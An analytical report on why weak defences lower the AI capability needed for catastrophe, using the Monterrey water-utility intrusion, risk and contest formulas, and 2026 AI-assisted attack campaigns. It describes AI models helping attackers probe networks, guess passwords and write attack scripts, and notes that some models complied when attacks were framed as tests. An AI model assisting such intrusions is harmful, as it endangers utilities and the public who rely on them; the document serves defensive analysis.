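# When weak defences, not strong AI, set the threshold for catastrophe

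## What does it mean for weak defences to set the threshold for catastrophe?

A threat model describes who could cause a particular harm, how they would do it, and what would have to go wrong for them to succeed. In AI safety, most threat models for catastrophe start with the AI. Researchers ask how capable a system would have to be before it, or somebody using it, could kill large numbers of people or bring down essential services, and developers then test whether their newest model is close to that level. Other threat models start with the defences. In these, the AI is ordinary for its time, and the catastrophe happens because the people and institutions that should have prevented it were too weak or too busy to do so.

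A real intrusion shows the difference. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 and used Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model, to explore it. Although the attacker had shown no prior interest in pumps or valves, Claude found a server that connected the office network to the utility's operational technology (the computers that monitor and control physical equipment). It identified the server as a valuable target and noticed that a single password protected its web page. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of factory-set and likely local passwords, and tried them automatically in large numbers. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

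Now imagine the same attack on two other utilities. At the first, an engineer replaced the factory password on the day the server arrived, and somebody on the night shift sees a burst of failed log-ins and disconnects the machine. At the second, the only technician left last spring, the post is still vacant, and the password is the one in the manual. The model, the script and the list of guesses are identical. One attempt ends as a few lines in a log and the other ends inside the control system. (Monterrey's utility falls somewhere between them: its gateway held, but its office network had not.)

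The capability needed to cause a catastrophe depends on the defender as well as the attacker, so it cannot be determined from the AI alone. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) similarly argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that whether a system mostly harms or mostly protects is not intrinsic to the technology, and that one system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Capability still matters in their account, where a system's raw abilities are the first of six factors and the social and technical setting is the last. A strong enough attacker would get past the night shift at the first utility too, but the strength required differs between utilities and can fall without any change in AI models.

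A defender is any person, organisation or institution whose work prevents, detects, contains or repairs harm, such as the night-shift operator, a public health laboratory or the staff who review what an AI agent has done. Defensive capacity is how much harmful activity a defender can stop, detect or recover from in a given time. Load is the amount of work that threats create for the defender, such as fixing flaws or examining alerts. A government's capacity as a defender depends heavily on state capacity, which is its ability to carry out its decisions and deliver its services. For example, a ministry may have excellent rules on water security but no one to inspect the waterworks.

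Uplift is how much using AI increases what an attacker can do, or the expected harm. The second utility complicates the idea that weak defences set the threshold for catastrophe. If the password is in the manual, a teenager could get in without AI, so AI has contributed little to the break-in. At Monterrey, Claude mostly added speed. Dragos judged that it spotted the gateway within hours and cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours, using techniques that were already public. Weak defences therefore do not automatically mean a large risk from AI. AI makes the difference where a defence is weak enough for a modest system to beat but strong enough to have kept out most people working unaided. It also makes a difference where thousands of targets were undefended and were safe only because nobody had time to try them all.

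### What counts as modest

Developers use "threshold" in a narrower sense. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. It stays fixed until someone revises the document that sets it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability to the protections each would require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds: High, which calls for safeguards before release, and Critical, which calls for them during development as well.

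A modestly capable system is one that falls below the level at which its developer's policy requires the strongest safeguards. OpenAI calls that level Critical, and a model below it can still be very capable. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical in cyber security if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only the general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, names Astra as the company's first model at that level. The GPT models that processed stolen data for the Monterrey attacker the previous winter were therefore modest by this standard, though still capable.

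The word "hardened" in that definition makes the rating depend on the target's defences as well as the model's ability. A model that can repeatedly break into neglected systems but fails against well-protected ones stays below Critical, and many essential services run on neglected systems. The threshold may also change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. New wording could change which models count as modest without changing what any of them could do to the utility with the vacant post.

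### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security planners have a formula that gives the defender a place of its own. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security from May of that year, it appears as:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, which the Federation of American Scientists says include weak institutions and governance as well as faulty software. Consequence is the harm that follows, which depends partly on how far the damage spreads and how people respond.

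To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose each of the two imaginary utilities faces 20 serious attempts a year, and a successful one costs $5 million. At the well-run utility, one attempt in 100 succeeds, so the expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $1 million a year. At the understaffed utility, 10 in 100 succeed, so the expected loss is $10 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and nothing else changes, the losses become $2 million and $20 million. The same AI has added $1 million of expected harm at the first utility and $10 million at the second, so a single figure for the model's uplift would be wrong for at least one of them.

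The formula also shows where people can intervene. Cold War governments reduced vulnerability by using hotlines, which made a misunderstanding less likely to start a war, and signed treaties limiting arsenals to limit the consequences of one. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, grew because criminals became more capable and because so many systems remained open to attack.

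But the Federation of American Scientists warns that the equation is a heuristic and that its three factors are not independent. Attackers adapt, and weaknesses shift as defenders respond. In the invented example, AI has doubled the attempts to 80 a year across the two utilities. Attackers who learn which utility is easier to breach will stop splitting their effort evenly, so suppose 70 attempts go to the understaffed one and 10 to the other. The vacancy that left the password unchanged also leaves nobody to restore service, so suppose a successful attack there costs $10 million. The expected losses are now $70 million at the understaffed utility and $0.5 million at the other. The gap has grown from tenfold to 140-fold, and a planner who estimated the three factors separately and multiplied them would have missed most of it. The dependence between factors can also reduce risk. Polio vaccination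 made people less vulnerable, and it also cut the effective threat because the virus had fewer people to spread through.

Official assessments have struggled with this. The US Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) acknowledges that it leaves out how terrorists change their tactics when defences change. It also uses only two quantities, how often an event happens and how bad it is, so a rise in attacks looks the same as a fall in defences.

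AI can blur the formula further, because an AI system may turn from a tool into a threat if its operators fail to oversee it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research use "state of vulnerability" to describe a world in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability for a malfunction to end in loss of control.

### Never built, in decline, or outrun

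People who say that defences are weak may mean any of three things. The defences may never have existed. They may be in absolute decline, which is a fall in defensive capacity itself through lost staff, money, skill, trust or legal power. Or they may be in relative decline, which means that capacity holds steady or even grows but falls behind the load. Again with invented figures, here are three utilities that have to fix flaws in their software:

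| Condition | Flaws fixed per month, five years ago | Flaws fixed per month, now | New flaws per month, five years ago | New flaws per month, now | Left unfixed each month, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Absolute decline | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Relative decline | 40 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 50 |

The utility in relative decline is the only one that has improved, so a manager there could truthfully report record performance even though its backlog is growing fastest.

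The three conditions call for different evidence. One break-in can show that a defence was weak, but showing decline requires measurements at two dates, and much of what looks like decline is old neglect that attackers have only now begun to exploit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have lasted for decades. Most of these problems come from defences that nobody ever built properly. They may still determine whether an attack succeeds, but they are not evidence that society is getting worse at defending itself.

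The two kinds of decline also need different remedies. Rehiring the lost staff would reverse the absolute decline in the table, but it would not help the utility in relative decline, which has lost no staff and needs either to double its output or to receive fewer flaws.

Relative decline is harder to separate from stronger AI. If AI is the reason that new flaws went from 40 a month to 100, then "the defence fell behind" and "AI became more capable" describe the same event, and a sceptic can fairly ask what the talk of defenders adds. Any successful attack also shows that the defence was too weak to stop it, so the thesis risks being true whatever happens. It has content only if someone measures defensive capacity separately from the outcome, such as by counting how many flaws the staff fixed last month or timing how long they took to notice an intruder in a drill. Researchers could then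 test whether an equally capable attacker does more damage where capacity is lower. That claim could be false, and for some kinds of attack it may be.

### How much harm is a catastrophe

Most harm from weak defences is far from catastrophic. The Monterrey break-in was part of a campaign that reached nine Mexican government agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the attacker stole large amounts of official and civilian data. Even if the attacker had found the correct gateway password, the break-in would not have become a disaster, because the attacker would still have needed to know what to do with a water system, and Dragos found that current models offer no new abilities specific to industrial control.

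The next level up is a national-level event. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security set minimums for several kinds of event. A cyberattack on data qualifies at $1 billion in losses, while one with physical effects qualifies at $100 million or a single death. A cyberattack on a waterworks that killed one person would therefore count, but a $900 million attack on financial records would not. Stix and colleagues take the $1 billion figure, the highest of the economic minimums, and adjust it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. This is a convenient marker for the low end of serious harm, though it is not an official definition of catastrophe. The department also counted only events with a clear beginning and end and excluded political and economic trends, so a slow loss of defensive capacity could not appear on its list.

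Harms to the whole world rank above that. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Many scholars, including those Stix and colleagues follow, use "existential" more broadly, to cover anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. The U.S. Code also has a lesser category, the catastrophic incident, which may include an event that rapidly exceeds the resources of state and local authorities. Under that definition, the same flood or cyberattack could be catastrophic in one county and manageable in the next.

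These levels are very far apart. Stix and colleagues searched the literature for loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to put a dollar cost on, and found 12, ranging from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The least costly is more than 20 times their national threshold, and the most costly, human extinction, is nearly 400,000 times that threshold. On their logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, the national threshold is at 62, which makes the levels above it look much closer than they are.

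Evidence about one level of harm does not automatically apply to the next, mainly because larger harms usually require many defenders to fail together. If ten utilities each have a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given attack, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same gateway with the same flaw, the chance may be close to one in ten. A planner could not determine which case applies from a hundred reports of break-ins at single utilities.

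Recovery also gets harder as the scale of damage grows. A government can send engineers to a damaged town, and allies can send them to a damaged country, but a global catastrophe leaves few outsiders to help. But a large attack also draws a response that a small one would not, so a record of small successes may exaggerate what the same attackers could do at scale. Past data alone cannot settle the matter. The Department of Homeland Security cautioned that where it relied on historical records, it may not have adequately captured the rare events with the worst consequences.

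## How does a weaker defence lower the capability an attack needs?

A weaker defence lets a less capable attacker succeed. Simple arithmetic shows how much less capable the attacker can be, and the calculation differs for a single barrier, a series of layers and a team working through a list of alerts. Unless they come from a named work, the numbers here only illustrate how each mechanism behaves and are not estimates for a real waterworks.

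### Strength against strength

Give the attacker an ability score, a, and the defence a strength score, d. A common formula for the chance p that one attempt succeeds is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

The attack's probability of success, p, depends only on the gap between the attacker's and defender's scores, and is one half when they are equal. Each point the attacker gains or the defender loses multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

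A utility might face 1,000 attempts a year and have a regulator that tolerates one success in ten years. That is one success in 10,000 attempts, so p must stay below 0.0001 and a − d below about −9.21. An attacker therefore needs an ability of about d − 9.21 to break the limit, and that figure falls by one point for every point the defence loses.

If a starts at 0 and d at 12, the utility can expect one success every 163 years and has 2.79 points to spare. How long that margin lasts depends on both sides:

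| Change each year | Limit crossed after | Attacker's ability at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| a rises by 0.5 | 5.6 years | 2.8 |
| a rises by 0.5 and d falls by 0.5 | 2.8 years | 1.4 |
| d falls by 0.5 | 5.6 years | 0 |
| a rises by 1 and d rises by 0.5 | 5.6 years | 5.6 |

The last column shows the four different capability thresholds that a perfectly informed developer would have set for this one utility. In the third row, the AI has not improved. The fourth row shows a relative decline.

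More attempts also shrink the utility's margin. If AI lets attackers make 10,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, p must stay below 0.00001 and the gap below −11.51. That cuts the margin by 2.3 points, even though no one has become more skilled. With a still rising by 0.5 a year, the gap crosses the limit in just under a year.

Reliability engineers have long used a model of this kind, called a stress-strength model, in which a component fails when the stress on it exceeds its strength. Both vary from case to case, so the model gives a probability of failure. According to *The Stress-Strength Model And Its Generalizations*, Birnbaum was perhaps one of the first to study the model in this setting, in a 1956 paper about mass-produced parts. *The Inverse Weibull Survival Distribution and its Proper Application* (2013) describes a version in which strength falls steadily over time while the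 stress is random. This version fits many mechanical components, as well as patients weakened by long chemotherapy who then have a relapse of unpredictable severity.

In such a model, lowering a component's strength can make failure much more likely even if the stress stays the same. For one stress distribution in that family, the chance that the stress exceeds a strength of x is exp(−x²). A component with a strength of 3 fails about once in 8,100 cases. If its strength is halved to 1.5, it fails about once in 9.5 cases, roughly 850 times as often.

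Economists reached similar mathematics by studying contests such as wars, lawsuits and election campaigns. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe each side's performance as its effort plus some luck, and the higher performance wins. This is the engineers' model with an opponent in place of the weather. If the luck follows the "extreme value" distribution, the result is the formula above. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that formula for conflicts, with an added constant for how decisive a given lead is. Hirshleifer also showed that one more unit of effort shifts the outcome equally whichever side adds it, which is why taking a point off the defence helps an attacker as much as an extra point of ability.

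The main alternative comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In its simplest form, an attacker who puts in effort A against a defender who puts in effort D wins with probability A / (A + D). *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a recent overview of such models, recommends this one for problems of cybersecurity investment. Jia and colleagues show that taking logarithms of effort turns one of the two formulas into the other. One point on the scale then means multiplying effort by 2.7, and the utility's 9.21-point lead means a defensive effort nearly 10,000 times the attacker's, which seems implausibly large. Tullock's general version raises both efforts to a power, which gives the side with more effort a better chance of winning. With a power of 3, the defender would need only about 22 times the attacker's effort.

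The choice of formula matters most when the defender has spent nothing. Under Tullock's formula, that defender loses to any attacker who spends anything, while Hirshleifer's leaves the defender some chance of winning. Hirshleifer expected Tullock's formula to suit open battlefields with full information, and his own to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Conditions in a computer network seem closer to the second kind.

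Hirshleifer's version also gives a reason a defence might decline. In one example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, while the second does best by spending nothing and accepting a 6.7% chance of winning. A utility that would bear only a small part of the damage from an attack might make the same choice, even though its customers would not.

All these formulas are least reliable for rare events, which are the ones that matter for catastrophe. Suppose the luck in the contest follows a bell curve with the same spread as in the original formula. When the attacker trails by one standard deviation, the original formula gives a 14% chance of success and the bell curve gives 16%. At a gap of −9.21, the original formula gives 1 in 10,000 and the bell curve gives about 1 in 5 million. A researcher could fit either curve to a large set of ordinary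 break-ins and still not know which one describes the rare success.

Another weakness is the assumption that each attempt is independent of the others. If Claude's list at Monterrey did not contain the right password, trying a thousand guesses from it was no more likely to work than trying one.

### Where AI adds the most

The same formula shows how uplift depends on the defence. In this table, AI gives the attacker one extra point of ability:

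| a − d before AI | Successes per 1,000 attempts without AI | Successes per 1,000 attempts with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| −5 | 6.7 | 18 | 11 |
| 0 | 500 | 731 | 231 |
| 4 | 982 | 993 | 11 |

The AI raises p by only about 0.0002 against a very strong defence, and by 0.23 when attacker and defence are equally matched. When the defence has mostly gone, at a gap of 4, the AI adds only 0.011, because the attacker was already very likely to succeed. The same AI model therefore gives more uplift as a defence decays, until the two sides are equal, after which the uplift shrinks.

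Hirshleifer chose the formula partly because it has this shape, since armies seem to gain most from going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. In real contests, the gain may not peak exactly at equality. Hirshleifer cites Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which found the turning point slightly away from equality. Dupuy attributed this to the greater effectiveness of German units.

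Researchers may therefore find almost no uplift in an experiment because the target they picked was so well defended that nobody got in, or so poorly defended that everybody did.

But the smallest increase in the table could still be the most important. At a gap of −9 and with 1,000 attempts a year, AI raises the rate of successful attacks from one every eight years to one every three. If a success there would poison a city, and a success against the weakest target would deface a website, then the extra 0.2 successes a year matter far more than the extra 231. The table also counts successes per attempt, so it misses the effect of volume. An undefended target that draws ten attempts a year suffers about ten successful attacks. If AI makes attacks so cheap that the target draws 1,000 attempts, it suffers almost 1,000 successful attacks, and nearly all of that increase comes from the extra attempts.

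The peak at equality depends on AI multiplying an attacker's effort. AI might instead add a fixed amount, as one hired assistant would. In Tullock's simple formula, against a defence of 100 units, one extra unit raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2% if they started with 1 unit, but only from 50% to 50.2% if they started with 100. Under that assumption, novices gain the most, even against fairly strong defences.

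### Layers that fail together

Few important systems rely on one barrier. A system might have four layers, such as a password, a monitoring system, a manual check and an emergency shut-off, each of which stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. If the layers are independent, the share of attacks that get past all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If two of the layers weaken until they stop only 50%, the share rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 in 10,000. At 1,000 attempts a year, the average rises from one successful attack every ten years to five every two years.

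Applying the earlier formula to each layer separately shows that an attacker about one point less able can now get through as often as the original attacker did before the decline. Counting the layers would not reveal this change, because there are still four.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident normally happens only if the holes line up. Multiplying the percentages is valid only when the weaknesses in each layer are independent of those in the others. Often they are not, and the result is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing.

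For example, the two weakened layers might both depend on one technician who covers half the shifts. Both layers stop every attack when the technician is at work and none otherwise. Each still stops 50% of attacks on average, but they fail together, so the share getting through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 50 in 10,000. An attacker who learns the rota and attacks only when the technician is away gets 100 in 10,000 through.

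A rare fault can do as much damage if every layer shares it. Suppose that in one attack out of 100 the attacker has a stolen administrator account that switches off all four layers, and that each layer still stops 90% of attacks overall. About 101 attacks in 10,000 now succeed, although each layer tested separately would score the same 90% as before. Adding more layers could not bring the figure below 100 if the same account controlled them.

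Dung and Mai compare seven methods for making AI systems safe against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many of their weaknesses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a related result for finance. When many AI agents run on one underlying model, a fault in the model creates a minimum level of risk that redundancy cannot reduce. The shared model also becomes an attractive target, they add, because breaking it once affects every agent that uses it. They offer the structure of an argument and have not yet fitted it to real data.

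All this assumes an attack has to cross every layer. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) instead models an attacker who moves from machine to machine along the path with the best chance of success. If a contractor's remote connection passes through only two of the layers that each stop 90% of attacks, 1 attack in 100 gets in that way, and a utility gains nothing by spending its whole budget on the main route. Corsi and colleagues expect attackers to have a natural advantage with AI partly for this reason, since exploiting an existing flaw takes less coordination than defending everything.

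Some barriers also stand side by side. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of a levee, which protects a town only as well as its lowest section. Four independent barriers that each hold 90% of the time let through 1 attack in 10,000 if they stand one behind another, but about 34 in 100 if they stand side by side like sections of a levee. Planners therefore have to find out how the barriers are arranged before they multiply the failure rates.

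### When the work piles up

Many defences consist of people working through a list, such as alerts to examine, samples to test or flaws to fix. They can fail with nobody outwitting them. Let 100 tasks arrive each week at random times, and let a team that takes them in order be able to clear 110. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is:

average time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − load)

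At a capacity of 110, the average is 0.1 weeks, or about 17 hours. If budget cuts reduce capacity to 101, the average rises to a full week, so an 8% cut makes the defence ten times slower. Raising the load from 100 to 109 with the original staff would have the same effect. If capacity falls below 100, there is no stable average. A team that clears 95 tasks a week falls behind by five every week and has 260 waiting after a year.

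Delay lowers the capability an attack needs because it gives a slow or clumsy attacker time to finish. In this queue, the chance that a task takes longer than t weeks is exp(−(capacity − load) × t). Suppose an intruder sets off an alert on the way in and then needs three days to do serious damage. The alert is still unresolved after three days 1.4% of the time if the team has a capacity of 110, and 65% of the time if it has a capacity of 101. An attacker who needs ten days against the slower team has the same chance of finishing before the alert is resolved as one who needs a single day against the faster team.

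The attacker can also add to the defenders' workload with false alarms, which take time to examine. A system that can only set off nine more of them a week has very little capability, but it could still slow the well-staffed team to the speed of the depleted one.

A manager could easily miss the danger, because the cut reduces the team's idle time from about 9% to 1%, which looks like a gain in efficiency. A queue this close to its limit also takes years to settle to the long-run average the formula gives, so the first few months after the cut would look better than that average.

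Real teams, however, do not take every task in order. If the team with a capacity of 101 can recognise the ten most dangerous tasks each week and drops everything else for them, it finishes those in about two hours on average. Such sorting is probably the best protection against overload, but it works only while attackers cannot make dangerous tasks look routine. A real backlog also stops growing at some point, because people start closing alerts without reading them, and the overload shows up later as missed attacks. The steep curve can also help defenders, since a tool that raised capacity from 101 back to 110 would cut the average time by 90%.

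### Attackers who choose their targets

The arithmetic so far has mostly treated attacks as chance events, like storms, that hit the strong and the weak alike. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) modifies an established model of shared security by replacing chance events with an attacker who chooses whom to hit. This small change to the mathematics has a large effect on the results.

In a hypothetical country with 100 utilities, 99 have a defence of 12, one has let its defence fall to 6, and the attackers have an ability of 0. Under the single-barrier formula, if the attackers spread 1,000 attempts a year evenly across all 100, they succeed on average about once every 32 years. If they find the weak utility and aim every attempt at it, they succeed about 2.5 times a year, 80 times as often. The average defence is still 11.94, so a national survey would show little change.

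If all 100 utilities had kept a defence of 12, attackers would need an ability of 2.8 to succeed more than once in ten years, whether they spread their attempts evenly or chose their targets. With one neglected utility, they need about 1.2 if they spread their attempts evenly, and only −3.2, six points less than the original 2.8, if they choose their targets.

In what Grossklags and colleagues call the weakest-target game, the attacker compromises whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. They suggest that it suits attackers who have automated tools and limited skills, or who earn little from each victim and want as many victims as possible for the least effort. A modestly capable attacker using AI roughly fits this description. When British banks introduced chip cards, fraudsters similarly moved to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and to purchases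 made without the card present.

In the simplest version of this game, a defender needs only to be slightly better protected than somebody else. Everyone keeps trying to edge above the lowest level of protection, so no stable set of choices exists, and the players nearly always spend more in total than would be best for the group. A central planner would leave one player almost undefended, insure that player against the loss, and let the attacker go there. Security staff do this with decoy computers. The approach makes sense when the attacker wants a machine for sending spam, but if the sacrificed player runs a waterworks, the plan would cause the catastrophe. In the more realistic version of the game, where protection can stop the attack, nobody is compromised if everybody protects fully.

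*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates ransomware gangs that cannot see which organisations are weak. Fifty gangs each pick 100 of 5,000 organisations at random, and attack only if the average level of security makes an attack look profitable. Two-thirds of what an organisation spends on security buys protection for the current round only, and the rest loses 40% of its value each round.

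At the start of the simulation, the average organisation could stop 28% of attacks. When organisations were free to make their own best choices, most spent nothing on security early on, and the average share of attacks they could stop fell almost to zero. In all 100 runs, they eventually lost everything. Requiring each organisation to spend at least 2% of its resources on security every round produced better results than free choice, but a 1% minimum still ended in total loss. Hastings and Sethumadhavan offer the simulation as a way to see how outcomes respond to changes in the inputs, not as a forecast, and they point out that real organisations have not lost all their wealth.

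In the model where attackers can see which organisations are weakly defended, one organisation's weakness draws them away from the others, but in the model where they cannot, it makes attacking any organisation look worthwhile. In both models, when some organisations' defences weaken, less capable attackers can profit.

Attackers may also pass over the weakest target because they care more about how much damage a successful attack would do. In *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024), the attacker looks at how well two sites are defended and then attacks the one with the larger expected loss. Such an attacker would prefer a 5% chance of causing $50 million of damage to a 50% chance of causing $1 million. For an attacker who wants to cause a catastrophe, the relevant defence is the weakest among the targets that could produce one, and these may be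 few and well guarded.

Well-defended targets may be less well guarded against attacks that come through their suppliers. *Interdependent Defense Games* models attacks that can pass from one victim to another, sometimes even when the second has paid for security. If a direct attack on a hardened plant works once in 10,000 attempts, but half of all attacks on its software supplier succeed and a fifth of those spread to the plant, an attacker who goes through the supplier has a 10% chance of success. The supplier might have nothing worth stealing and no reason to expect an attack.

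An attacker also has to find the weak target. *Botnet economics and devising defence schemes from attackers own reward processes* (2013) reports that when attackers cannot tell a target's security level in advance and lose time and money by guessing wrong, poorly protected targets do better by hiding their weakness and well-protected ones by advertising their strength. Many neglected systems have probably survived because attackers did not know they were weak, but with AI, looking for them takes less effort, as it did at Monterrey.

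## Have modest attackers already succeeded because defences were weak?

Attackers of modest skill have broken into important systems many times, usually through a gap that a routine safeguard would have closed. Whether each case is a reason to fear a catastrophe depends on how skilled the attacker or the AI was, which ordinary safeguard was missing, and whether that safeguard would have stopped the attack. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a blocked attacker could have tried another way in.

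### Four attacks without AI

AI played no known part in these four attacks:

| Attack | Attacker | Missing safeguard | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | Criminals using the DarkSide gang's ransomware | A second proof of identity on an old remote-access account | Probably |
| Costa Rican government, 2022 | Conti, a large professional ransomware gang | Probably the same, at the finance ministry | Perhaps only for a while |
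| Aliquippa water authority, US, 2023 | A group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard | A new password in place of the factory one | Almost certainly |
| Change Healthcare, US, 2024 | Criminals working with the ALPHV gang | A second proof of identity on a remote-access portal | Probably |

Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a US Senate committee that the stolen password was complicated but that the account had no second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. As far as investigators could tell, the attackers reached only the company's business computers. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and much of the East Coast ran short of petrol.

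An easy way in does not prove that the attacker was unskilled. The Conti gang had dozens of staff, and its attack on Costa Rica disabled the tax and customs systems and led the president to declare a national emergency. According to the security firm AdvIntel, Conti got in with stolen log-in details, but a gang of that size would probably have found another way. The attackers who targeted the water authority in Aliquippa had a state behind them, but the controller there still had its factory password, 1111. Staff switched to manual control and the water kept running.

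Change Healthcare processes medical claims for a large share of American hospitals and pharmacies. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth, told Congress that criminals got in with stolen credentials and released ransomware nine days later. UnitedHealth put the cost for 2024 at about $3 billion, more than twice the $1.4 billion marker for a national-level event. A missing log-in check helped the criminals cause harm on that scale without any known use of AI.

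Simple methods remained common the following year. *Cyber roundup* (2025), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, found nothing particularly advanced or novel in most of that year's prominent British attacks, whose targets included Marks & Spencer, Jaguar Land Rover and Heathrow.

### People attacking with AI

In the best-documented AI-assisted case, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries, according to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). (A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.) The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, averaging about 15 firewalls a day. The attacker had left attack plans, code and victims' details on a server that anyone could open, so Amazon's investigators could see the failures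 as well as the successes.

Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools, but could not compile custom attack code or work out why an attempt had failed. They made up for some of this by using at least two commercial AI services to write scripts and step-by-step plans. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left the management pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords. At several organisations, the attacker also copied the complete database of log-in details and targeted backup servers, which is often preparation for ransomware.

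The attacker's own notes suggest that the missing safeguards would have stopped the attack. The attacker recorded repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates or closed unneeded connections, and described one victim's key systems as "well-protected". When the attacker met a hardened network, they moved on to an easier one. This comes close to a test of the argument about weak defences, because one attacker used the same set of tools against defences of different strengths and succeeded where they were weak.

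The attack campaign was not an experiment. Amazon did not publish the number of failed log-ins, so nobody can work out a success rate. Some organisations owned several of the 600 firewalls, so there were fewer organisations than firewalls. The "well-protected" systems belonged to a confirmed victim, which shows that one organisation can have weak outer defences and strong inner ones.

By the autumn, attackers no longer had to assemble such a toolkit themselves. In August 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free program that connects to almost any language model and directs AI agents through a break-in, given a goal in ordinary words. The engineer later removed it, but copies kept circulating. The FBI found that Artex let people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once, and that some break-ins went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026,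 *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

Artex can use the leading American models, but the most common models on the attackers' systems described in the FBI's alert were from DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are cheap and capable enough for the job, and they did not refuse when the user called the attack a test, so the attackers did not wait for the strongest AI. They often broke into systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and applications that a single department had built.

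The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, described the wider trend in November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses that attackers used were new, and good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agency also found the AI tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might be quieter. A week later, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the NCSC's American counterpart, CISA, reported "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It likewise found that the tools change the speed and scale of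 attacks but not the techniques or the vulnerabilities.

Two agencies with access to real incidents therefore give nearly the same answers to the three questions, but they can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed. If AI-assisted attacks are noisy and the most skilled ones are quiet, the agencies' accounts will overrepresent simple attacks. The scale is also uncertain, because a CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026) how many federal agencies were affected. A "preventable" attack is one that a known measure would have stopped, even if the organisation had no one free to apply it. In December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so its view that the autumn's attacks were familiar should not be read as a forecast.

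The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning dated 5 December, reports that AI-enabled attackers quickly link several minor configuration errors until they have administrative control. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. It does not mean the tools are superhuman.) Security teams usually fix the most severe faults first, and each of these errors may be near the bottom of the list. Fixing any one of them would break that chain, but an AI agent can search for another with little effort. The FBI therefore recommends starting with the errors that lie on a path to critical systems, whatever their individual severity.

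### Japan's October

The largest recorded jump in break-ins happened in Japan. The figures come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary by the country's privacy regulator of the data breaches that companies reported after unauthorised access:

| Month, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting more than 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
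| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
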